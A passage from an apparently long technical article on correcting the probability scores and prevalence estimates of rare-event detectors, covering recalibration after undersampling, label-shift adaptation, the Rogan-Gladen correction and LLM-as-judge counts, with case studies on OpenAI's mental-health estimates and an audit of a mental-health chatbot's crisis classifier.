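| Too close to 0.5 | 0.2% | 0.15 | 0.018 | 0.016 | 0.016 | 0.082 |
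| Too close to 0.5 | 2% | 1.30 | 0.02 | 0.11 | 0.12 | 0.42 |
| Too close to 0.5 | 11% | 5.07 | 0.17 | 0.27 | 0.25 | 0.65 |
| Too close to 0 or 1 | 0.2% | 0.88 | 0.088 | 0.045 | 0.045 | 0.082 |
| Too close to 0 or 1 | 2% | 5.69 | 0.75 | 0.31 | 0.12 | 0.42 |
| Too close to 0 or 1 | 11% | 12.11 | 2.48 | 0.88 | 0.26 | 0.65 |

The sampling formula is perfect in the first three rows but the worst method in all the others. When scores are too close to 0 or 1 and the average probability is 0.2%, its typical error is four times that average. Platt scaling on log-odds never does that badly. Isotonic regression uses only the order of the scores, so its error is the same whatever is wrong with them, but it needs a lot of data. At an average probability of 0.2%, using ten times as many cases halved its error. For scores that were correct for the undersampled data, the same increase reduced the error of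 Platt scaling on log-odds by two thirds.

A smooth curve helps only if there are enough events and the relationship is curved. At an event rate of 0.2%, 100,000 cases contain about 220 events, and the curve was never clearly better than the straight line. At 2%, with about 2,000 events, the curve cut the error by more than half for scores that were too close to 0 or 1, but almost tripled it for scores that needed only the sampling correction. Many teams have far fewer than 220 events, and for them these results support using the straight line or a single constant.

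The invented errors probably make the formula look worse than it would with a well-trained model. In a fourth set of simulations, the scores were right on average but contained random noise. The formula's error at 2% was then 0.54 percentage points, compared with 0.51 for Platt scaling on log-odds. Phelps and colleagues also trained a small neural network to recognise one class of forest cover in real data, in which 7% of the 38,500 cases were events, and kept a tenth of the non-events. Lower values of the logarithmic score are better:

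| Correction | Logarithmic score |
|---|---|
| Platt on log-odds | 493 |
| Smooth curve on log-odds | 493 |
| Formula | 500 |
| Smooth curve on the scores themselves | 505 |
| Isotonic | 519 |
| Platt | 523 |

Here the formula did better than three methods that had labelled data to learn from.

The Brier score barely reflects such differences. In the simulations at 0.2% with scores that were correct for the undersampled data, the Brier score was 0.00213 for every method, from the perfect one to the worst. Phelps and colleagues therefore recommend comparing corrections by the logarithmic score. They also show that ordinary Platt scaling can lead a developer to choose the wrong model. A developer who applied it to all four sets of scores would prefer the set that was too close to 0.5 over the set that was perfect for the undersampled data.

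They advise using ordinary Platt scaling only if it would also have suited the model without undersampling. They give boosted trees and random forests as possible examples, because earlier studies found that these models' scores are too close to 0.5. But the gradient boosting models Liu trained had scores that were too extreme, so a developer should check the calibration slope of the actual model rather than rely on its type.

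### Recent comparisons

Corrections that work on log-odds also performed well in two large benchmarks from 2026. Berta and colleagues tested dozens of methods on nearly 2,000 combinations of model and data set, 1,159 of them with two classes. They ranked the methods by how often each beat the others on the Brier score. Averaged over three groups of two-class problems, the best were Platt scaling on log-odds, beta calibration and quadratic scaling, which adds a squared term to Platt scaling's straight line. A smooth spline came fourth. Methods that sort scores into bins often made predictions worse. Centred isotonic regression did better than the ordinary version.

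Manokhin and Grønhaug (2026), in *Classifier Calibration at Scale*, compared five methods on 21 kinds of classifier. They measured changes in log-loss, another name for the logarithmic score:

| Method | Average change in log-loss | Share of cases improved |
|---|---|---|
| Venn-Abers | −14.2% | 63% |
| Beta calibration | −13.7% | 67% |
| Platt scaling | −9.8% | 50% |

Isotonic regression slightly raised log-loss on average. The effect of recalibration varied widely between models. It usually helped weaker classifiers but often harmed the strongest ones, such as CatBoost, a form of gradient boosting. One reason may be that Manokhin and Grønhaug had to take the calibration cases out of the training data. Doing so is likely to be more harmful when the event is rare, because the model cannot learn from the events used for recalibration. Among the classical models that Berta and colleagues tested,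 no method consistently improved on leaving the scores alone.

Neither benchmark focuses on rare events or rebalanced models, whose uncorrected scores are much further from the true probabilities. Liu's experiments do cover models trained with SMOTE. Ordinary Platt scaling reduced their average expected calibration error from 0.061 to 0.021, and isotonic regression reduced it to 0.025. On the data set with 1.4% events, the errors were 0.004 and 0.006, respectively. These two low errors are weak evidence of good calibration, because the data set had only 34 events and a model that gave every case a score of 1.4% would also have an error close to zero.

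Recalibration can also leave much of the inflation in place. *Toward practical screening of mortality risk* describes an XGBoost model that predicts death, which occurred in about 13% of people. Its calibration intercept on test data was −1.81, so the predicted odds were about six times too high. This is close to the −1.9 that fully balancing the classes would cause, although the inflation may have had another source. After isotonic regression on a validation set, the intercept was still −0.73, and the predicted odds were still about twice what they should have been. The Brier score improved from 0.097 to 0.055, so a reader who saw only that score would probably have thought the problem was solved.

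### When prevalence changes after deployment

Correct probabilities become wrong if the event becomes more or less common. Under a pure prior shift, where events and non-events otherwise look the same as before, every odds is wrong by the same factor. If the old prevalence was π₀ and the new one is π₁, the correction is

new odds = old odds × [π₁/(1 − π₁)]/[π₀/(1 − π₀)]

If prevalence falls from 1% to 0.1%, the correction multiplies the odds by 0.099, so a probability of 50% becomes 9%. The same correction undoes the effect of balanced training when π₀ is set to 50%.

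Operators often don't know the new prevalence. In 2002, Saerens, Latinne and Decaestecker published a way to estimate it from unlabelled cases with the expectation-maximisation (EM) algorithm. *Maximum Likelihood with Bias-Corrected Calibration is Hard-To-Beat at Label Shift Adaptation* (2019) gives the steps:

1. Start with the old prevalence as the estimate.
2. Correct every score as if the current estimate were the new prevalence.
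3. Take the average of the corrected scores as the next estimate.
4. Repeat steps 2 and 3 until the estimate stops changing.

Suppose unsafe conversations become three times as common for the three-score detector, rising to 300 in 100,000. More conversations get the two higher scores, but the uncorrected scores add up to only 135. Correcting them for the prevalence this implies, 0.135%, raises the sum to 170, and repeating the correction with each new estimate brings it to 300. The final scores are also correct, with the top one rising from 0.40 to 0.67.

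According to *Label Shift Estimation With Incremental Prior Update* (2026), the method finds the true prevalence only if the classifier is fully calibrated and reasonably accurate. If the three-score detector's odds are three times too high and nothing else has changed, the first average score implies 238 unsafe conversations instead of 100. The algorithm then raises the scores again, as if events had become more common, and settles at about 2,080. Temperature scaling is therefore a poor preparation, because its average predictions differed systematically from the true class shares in the 2019 paper's test on photographs, even on data like those used for calibration. Fitting a constant as well corrects this, and with two classes it amounts to Platt scaling on log-odds. *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Prior-Shift Adaptation* (2021) reports that combining this calibration with the algorithm gave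 better results in experiments than retraining the classifier with weights for the new prevalence.

The EM algorithm can also correct the scores of a model trained on rebalanced data, as long as those scores are calibrated for the rebalanced data. The starting prevalence must then be the share of events in the rebalanced data, such as 50%.

The EM algorithm can produce large errors if the inputs themselves change. Suppose 4,000 of the 100,000 conversations are now about crime fiction and get a score of 0.04, although all of them are safe. They replace safe conversations with the lowest score, so there are still 100 unsafe conversations. Even if the scores were correct before the change, the extra scores of 0.04 raise the algorithm's estimate to 4,120 unsafe conversations. The algorithm then raises the score of 0.04 to 0.64, when it should have lowered it to 0.008, because only 40 of the 5,000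 conversations with that score are unsafe. An operator who sees such a jump in estimated prevalence needs labels from the new traffic to find out whether the prevalence or the inputs themselves have changed.

### Converting the threshold

A strictly increasing correction always gives a higher score a higher probability. It therefore leaves the ranking, the ROC curve and the AUC unchanged, and it cannot make a detector better at telling events from non-events. The sampling formula, intercept-only recalibration and temperature scaling are all strictly increasing, as are Platt scaling and beta calibration when the fitted curve rises.

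Correcting the scores leaves the flags unchanged only if the operator applies the same function to the threshold. After balanced training, the three-score detector gives scores of 0.9985, 0.977 and 0.17, and a threshold of 0.5 flags 1,100 conversations, including 80 of the 100 unsafe ones. The sampling formula converts the scores back to 0.4, 0.04 and 0.0002, so the detector flags nothing if the threshold stays at 0.5. The same formula converts the threshold to 0.001, which flags the same 1,100 conversations.

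Recalibration can look harmful if the threshold is not converted as well. Liu found that applying Platt scaling after SMOTE lowered F1 at a threshold of 0.5 from 0.546 to 0.511, and explained that recalibration improves the probabilities, not the labels at that threshold. Converting the threshold would probably remove much of this loss.

Isotonic regression makes it harder to convert the threshold because it creates ties. *Trustworthy Calibration or Vulnerability?* (2026) notes that it can also disrupt the ranking, especially when the calibration set is small. If it gives every score between 0.35 and 0.60 the same probability, a team that used a threshold of 0.45 must now flag that whole range or none of it. The coarse scores of language models cause the same problem. The team can avoid this by applying its threshold to the original scores and using the recalibrated ones only as probabilities.

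A change in prevalence also moves the equivalent threshold on the original scores, even if the costs stay the same. Suppose an operator flags cases with a probability of at least 0.5%, and prevalence falls from 1% to 0.1%. The old model assigns 4.8% to cases whose probability is now 0.5%, so the threshold on the old scores has to rise to 4.8%.

### A worked sequence

Suppose a team is building a detector for an event with a prevalence of 0.1% and considers a miss as bad as 200 false alarms.

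1. **Train on the natural class mix, or undo the rebalancing.** The team has too many non-events to process, so it keeps one in 100. It then multiplies the odds of every score by 1/100. A raw score of 0.43 becomes 0.75%.
2. **Recalibrate at the natural prevalence.** The team labels 200,000 random conversations that played no part in training, or fewer if it samples high scores more often and weights the results. The labels reveal about 200 events. The team uses half of the sample to fit Platt scaling on log-odds. Suppose it finds c = −0.9 and d = 0.9. The 0.75% then becomes 0.5%.
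3. **Check on the other half.** The corrected scores there add up to 104, and there are 97 events. The ratio of 0.93 is well within the 20% or so that chance can explain with 100 events. The team also compares scores with event frequencies on a log-odds scale, because errors at different scores could cancel out in the total.
4. **Set the threshold from the costs.** It is 1/201, or about 0.5%. If the alarm software can use only raw scores, the equivalent threshold is 0.43.

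A conversation right at this threshold has a raw score of 0.43, but its probability of being unsafe is only about 0.5%. A team with only a dozen known events cannot fit c and d reliably. It can still do the first step and set the threshold from the costs, then label enough random conversations to rule out severe inflation.

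## How common is the event, if the detector overcounts it?

An operator can't tell how common unsafe conversations are from the number of flags alone. The earlier detector, with 95% recall and 95% specificity, flags 5.09% of conversations, about 51 times the true prevalence of 0.1%.

The flag rate is higher than the event's true rate when false alarms outnumber missed events, and equals it when the two counts are the same. At a threshold of 0.4, the three-score detector flags 60 safe conversations and misses 60 unsafe ones, so its flag rate is correct. If the threshold is then lowered to raise recall, the detector flags more conversations and the flag rate becomes too high.

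### The Rogan-Gladen correction

An operator who knows the detector's recall and specificity can work back from the flag rate to the prevalence. Flags consist of detected events and false alarms, so

flag rate = prevalence × recall + (1 − prevalence) × (1 − specificity)

Collecting the terms that contain the prevalence gives

flag rate = (1 − specificity) + prevalence × (recall + specificity − 1)

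and therefore

prevalence = (flag rate + specificity − 1)/(recall + specificity − 1)

Rogan and Gladen published this correction in 1978 for medical screening tests. For the detector above, the numerator is 0.0509 + 0.95 − 1 = 0.0009 and the denominator is 0.9, so the prevalence is 0.1%.

The numerator is the flag rate minus the false-positive rate, here 5.09% minus 5.00%. Because this difference is so small, the estimate is very sensitive to errors in the assumed specificity. An operator who assumed a specificity of 95.1% instead of 95.0% would get a prevalence of 0.21%, about twice the true value. Assuming 94.9% would give a negative prevalence. Errors in recall matter much less, since assuming a recall of 85% instead of 95% gives a prevalence of 0.11%.

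To measure specificity precisely enough to get the corrected prevalence to within 20% of its true value, the operator would have to label about 5.6 million random conversations. The operator could estimate prevalence just as precisely by labelling about 96,000 random conversations and ignoring the detector. Even if the operator knew the error rates exactly, the corrected count of unsafe conversations in one batch of 100,000 could be anywhere from zero to about 250, because the number of false alarms varies by chance.

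The denominator is Youden's index. *Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation* (2026) warns that the correction becomes unstable when the index is small. For rare events, the correction can be unstable even when the index is high, as it is here.

### Counts made by language-model judges

Many researchers now use a language model as a "judge" that decides whether a text has some property, such as being unsafe or correct. The share of texts with a positive verdict is a flag rate, so it has the same bias. Lee, Zeng and colleagues (2025), in *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations*, apply the Rogan-Gladen correction, with recall and specificity estimated from human labels. They show that the uncorrected share is too high when the true share is below

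(1 − specificity)/(2 − specificity − recall)

and too low when it is above. For a judge with 90% recall and 70% specificity, the dividing line is 75%. Rare events are usually far below the line, so most judges overcount them.

Lee and colleagues also calculate when a corrected judge gives a more precise estimate than the human labels alone. None of the seven judges they tested on people's preferences between chatbot answers met this condition. If an event has a prevalence of 0.1%, a judge with 95% recall would need a false-positive rate below about 0.085% to meet it.

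Dobi, Manickavasagam and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring the Prevalence of Policy-Violating Content with ML-Assisted Sampling and LLM Labeling*, describe how Pinterest estimates the share of views that go to rule-breaking content. They calculate that at a prevalence of 0.1%, an LLM judge with a false-positive rate of 0.1% makes about as many false detections as true ones. If its recall is 90%, the measured prevalence is 90% too high. They therefore design the judge's instructions to minimise false positives while keeping recall acceptable. As a rule of thumb, they apply the Rogan-Gladen correction once the false-positive rate reaches a tenth of the measured prevalence. For a prevalence of 0.1%, that threshold is about 0.01%, and showing that a judge stays below it requires about 30,000 labelled harmless items with no false positives.

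Many human-labelled samples are far smaller. *On the limits and opportunities of AI reviewers* (2026) describes a judge that decided whether pairs of reviewers' comments were similar. It wrongly matched 3 of 94 dissimilar pairs, a false-positive rate of 3.2%, and the researchers used this rate to correct results for 65,704 pairs. With so few errors, the true rate could be between about 0.7% and 9%. If the judge called 5% of pairs similar, the corrected share would be 2.2% using the measured rate, 5.0% using a rate of 0.7%, and zero using a rate of 9%. The researchers' confidence intervals allow for this uncertainty.

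*Do LLM Recommenders Know When They're Hallucinating?* (2026) had even fewer labels for its judge, which checked whether items recommended by language models were in a catalogue. For the film collection MovieLens, the specificity estimate rested on three labels, and three of the four corrected rates fell below zero. A small sample can also make a judge look perfect, so *Validating the Comparison, Not Just the Scorer* (2026) treats recall as uncertain even when the judge missed no events in the sample. It estimates the corrected difference between two experimental conditions at between −15 and +20 percentage points.

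Some judges undercount. *Catching One in Five* (2026) describes a judge with a recall of about 20% for defects in conversations with agents that handle transactions. If such a judge reported a defect in one case out of ten, the true share could be between 29% and 56%. That range is a rough illustration, because the study measured recall for types of defect, not for single turns of conversation. On one data set the judge flagged nothing, so the prevalence there can't be recovered from its flags.

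### Estimates from labelled traffic

An operator can avoid having to know the specificity by labelling a sample of flags. Wang, Dong and colleagues (2026), in *SCARCE*, use the formula

prevalence = flag rate × precision/recall

To estimate the event rate, multiply the flag rate by the precision, which gives the share of all cases that are correctly flagged events, then divide by recall to include the missed ones. For the detector with 95% recall, this gives 5.09% × 1.87% / 95% = 0.1%. About 5,000 labelled flags are enough to estimate the precision to within 20% of its value. But labelled flags don't measure recall, and if the assumed recall is twice the true value, the estimated event rate is half of what it should be. The precision also has to be measured on real traffic. On a balanced test set, this detector would have a precision of 95%, and using that value would give an event rate of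 5.09%, the same as the flag rate.

Averaging calibrated scores estimates prevalence without a threshold, but it only works while the scores stay calibrated, and a change in prevalence makes them miscalibrated. In the earlier example, where unsafe conversations tripled, the average score was less than half the true prevalence.

Prediction-powered inference combines a small random sample of labelled cases with a large number of unlabelled ones. In its simplest form,

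prevalence = flag rate in all traffic − (flag rate in the sample − share of events in the sample)

The part in brackets is the overcount. If the detector flags 509 of 10,000 sampled conversations and reviewers find that 10 of the 10,000 are unsafe, the overcount is 4.99 percentage points. Subtracting it from a flag rate of 5.09% leaves 0.1%. A tuned version controls how much weight the detector gets:

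prevalence = share of events in the sample + λ × (flag rate in all traffic − flag rate in the sample)

With λ = 1 this is the simple form, and with λ = 0 it uses only the labels.

Chen, Lu and colleagues (2026) prove in *Efficient Inference for Noisy LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluation* that in large samples even the simple form is more precise than the Rogan-Gladen correction for any imperfect judge that does better than chance. They tested the methods on judges that predicted which of two chatbot answers people preferred, with 40 to 50 human labels for each pair of chatbots. The 90% confidence intervals were 27 to 30 percentage points wide with the tuned version, 35 to 44 with the simple one, and 76 to 96 with Rogan-Gladen.

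In those tests, people preferred each chatbot about half the time. When events are rare, flags from a high-recall detector add very little information to the labels. For the detector with 95% recall and specificity, the best λ is about 0.02, and the tuned method reduces the number of labels needed by only 2%.

A stratified sample makes much better use of the same detector. The operator labels flagged and unflagged conversations at different rates and combines the results:

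prevalence = flag rate × share of events among flags + (1 − flag rate) × share of events among the rest

For this detector, the most precise design divides the labels equally between flagged and unflagged conversations. Reviewers would find about 168 unsafe conversations among 9,000 flagged ones, and probably none or one among 9,000 unflagged ones. These 18,000 labels would give an estimate roughly as precise as labeling 96,000 conversations chosen at random from the whole set.

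The next table shows how many labels each method needs to estimate a prevalence of 0.1% to within 20% when unlabelled traffic is unlimited. The figures for the first three methods come from the variance formulas of Chen and colleagues.

| Recall and specificity | Rogan-Gladen | Prediction-powered, simple | Prediction-powered, tuned | Stratified sample |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 60% and 99.9% | 330,000 | 134,000 | 74,000 | 41,000 |
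| 80% and 99% | 1.5 million | 970,000 | 90,000 | 27,000 |
| 95% and 95% | 5.6 million | 4.6 million | 94,000 | 18,000 |

Raising this detector's recall adds so many false alarms that the flag count alone becomes a worse estimate of the number of events. But it also leaves fewer events among the unflagged conversations, which makes the flags more useful for deciding which conversations to label.

Pinterest uses a finer version of this idea every day. Dobi and colleagues sample each item with a probability proportional to its views times a risk score, and use weights to correct for the unequal sampling. Violations were 6 to 11 times as common in this sample as when sampling by views alone. In simulations, making the risk scores much less accurate widened the confidence interval by 63% but caused almost no bias. Raising the scores to the fourth power, which gives them too much influence on the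 sampling, made the interval 2.9 times as wide as using them unchanged.

Labelling errors can distort the estimate even when the sampling design is careful. For example, a language model with a false-positive rate of 0.1% would wrongly label about nine of the 9,000 unflagged conversations as unsafe. Each one represents 10 to 11 conversations in every 100,000, so these errors would almost double the estimated prevalence. People could remove most of this error by checking only the conversations that the model labelled unsafe.

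### What has to stay the same?

Labels are expensive, so operators often reuse old ones. Each method then relies on something not having changed since:

| Method | What must be the same in the labelled data and in current traffic |
|---|---|
| Rogan-Gladen | Recall and specificity |
| Flag rate × precision/recall | Precision and recall |
| Average calibrated score | The chance of the event at each score |
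| Prediction-powered, simple | The overcount in percentage points |
| New random or stratified sample | Nothing about the detector, but the labels must be right |

Lee and colleagues prefer Rogan-Gladen despite its wide intervals because recall and specificity can stay the same when prevalence changes, but precision cannot. In their simulation, the true prevalence was 50% in the test data and between 25% and 75% in the labelled data. Rogan-Gladen stayed unbiased throughout, but the simple prediction-powered estimate and a precision-based estimate did not. Chen and colleagues assume that the labelled cases are a random sample of the same traffic and leave shifts in prevalence to future work. This difference in assumptions is the main reason the two groups recommend different methods.

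For rare events, neither formula is reliable with old labels. Suppose the flag rate of the detector with 95% recall rises from 5.09% to 5.27%. The share of conversations that are unsafe may have tripled from 0.1% to 0.3%. Or it may be unchanged, and the false-positive rate may have risen from 5.00% to 5.18% because people are discussing different things. Rogan-Gladen gives 0.30% in both cases and the formula with precision gives 0.10% in both, so only new labels can show which estimate is right.

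### OpenAI's estimates

In October 2025, OpenAI estimated that in a given week, 0.07% of users showed signs of possible psychosis or mania, 0.15% showed explicit signs of suicidal planning or intent, and 0.15% showed potentially heightened emotional attachment to ChatGPT. Some users belong to more than one group, so adding up the figures would count them more than once.

OpenAI explains in a footnote that it has to tolerate some false positives to get useful recall. Its example is a disease that affects one in 10,000 people, for which even a highly accurate test may flag more healthy people than sick ones. OpenAI also warns that small differences in measurement can significantly change the numbers, and that its estimates may change materially as its definitions and methods develop.

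OpenAI did not publish the recall or specificity of its detection system, or say whether it corrected the figures for errors. OpenAI's *Addendum to GPT-5 System Card* (2025), released the same day, reports how well its models respond in deliberately difficult cases, not how accurately the system detects such cases. The footnote describes flags, so it doesn't show that the published estimates are too high. They could already allow for false positives, and they could be too low if the system misses many people.

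If 0.07% is an uncorrected flag rate, the false-positive rate can't be much above 0.07%, because false positives alone would then exceed the total. The true share could still be lower or higher than 0.07%. It would be 0.025% with 80% recall and a false-positive rate of 0.05%, but 0.12% with 50% recall and a false-positive rate of 0.01%. OpenAI's *Introducing MentalHealthBench* (2026) mentions more than one billion weekly users, so a difference of 0.01 percentage points would now represent over 100,000 people.

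Counting users instead of messages can also make false positives more common, because someone who sends many messages has many chances of being wrongly flagged. If a detector wrongly flagged one message in 100,000 and a single flag were enough to count a user, about 0.05% of people who sent 50 messages in a given week would be wrongly counted. OpenAI does not explain how it turns results for messages into a count of users.

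Later work has focused on how models respond. MentalHealthBench, which OpenAI released in September 2026, tests models' answers in realistic mental-health conversations. A month earlier, Transluce, an independent evaluator, published tests of 77 model variants in more than 50,000 simulated conversations with users in crisis. Such tests can't be used to update the estimates of 0.07% and 0.15%, because the testers decide how many conversations involve a crisis.

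### What can flagged cases reveal about missed ones?

A smaller service has published much more detail about its detection. *Beyond Simulations* (Stamatis, Meyerhoff and colleagues, 2026) audited 20,000 conversations with Ash, a mental-health chatbot from Slingshot AI, which employs four of the paper's six authors. When a classifier in Ash detects signs of suicide or self-harm risk, it displays crisis resources. The chatbot can also offer them itself. A language-model judge read every conversation four times, and clinical psychologists then reviewed the conversations that the judge flagged but the classifier did not.

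| | September 2025 | December 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| Conversations | 10,000 | 10,000 |
| Positive verdicts needed for a judge flag | 1 of 4 | 3 of 4 |
| Judge flags | 576 | 224 |
| Of these, also flagged by the classifier | 300 | 156 |
| Reviewed by psychologists | 276 | 68 |
| Confirmed risk | 45 | 35 |
| Confirmed risk without crisis resources | 3 | 0 |

The psychologists confirmed 16% of the cases they reviewed in the first batch and 51% in the second. Flagging a conversation required more consistent judgments in the second batch, so the fall from 576 flags to 224 is not evidence that risk became less common.

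All three conversations without crisis resources involved self-harm rather than suicide. Stamatis and colleagues divide these three by the 800 judge flags and report a failure rate of 0.38%. But the psychologists reviewed only the 344 flagged conversations that the classifier had missed, and they found no risk in 264 of them. Among real events that the judge flagged, the failure rate is therefore between 0.6%, if the other 456 were all real, and 3.8%, if none were.

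Neither figure includes events that the judge missed. The psychologists read none of the 19,200 conversations without a judge flag, so Stamatis and colleagues call their result a lower bound. If one in 1,000 of those conversations involved a risk and received no crisis resources, there would be about 19 more failures. Some of these conversations may be unflagged by design, because the judge's instructions exclude urges to self-harm that a user is actively resisting with coping strategies.

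Reviewing flagged conversations measures precision but not recall, because reviewers don't see the unsafe conversations the detector missed. If they checked all 5,090 flags, they would find 95 unsafe conversations whether the other 94,910 conversations contained five more or 905 more. Recall would be 95% in the first case and 9.5% in the second.

In the first batch, the judge, a second detector, flagged 45 real events that Ash's classifier missed, so the classifier caught at most 300 of 345, or 87%, of the real events that the judge flagged. In the second batch, it caught at most 82%. These figures would apply to all events only if the judge and the classifier missed events independently. Veiled remarks are probably hard for both, so the classifier's recall over all events is likely to be lower. For example, one user explained a private code of symbols and colours for self-harm and suicidal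 thoughts. The classifier missed later messages that used only the code, although the chatbot understood them.

To measure what both systems miss, psychologists would have to read a random sample of the unflagged conversations. If they read 3,000 of the 19,200 and found no failures, they could conclude with 95% confidence that all 19,200 contained at most 17 failures. To show with the same confidence that there were at most three, they would have to read over half of the conversations without finding one.
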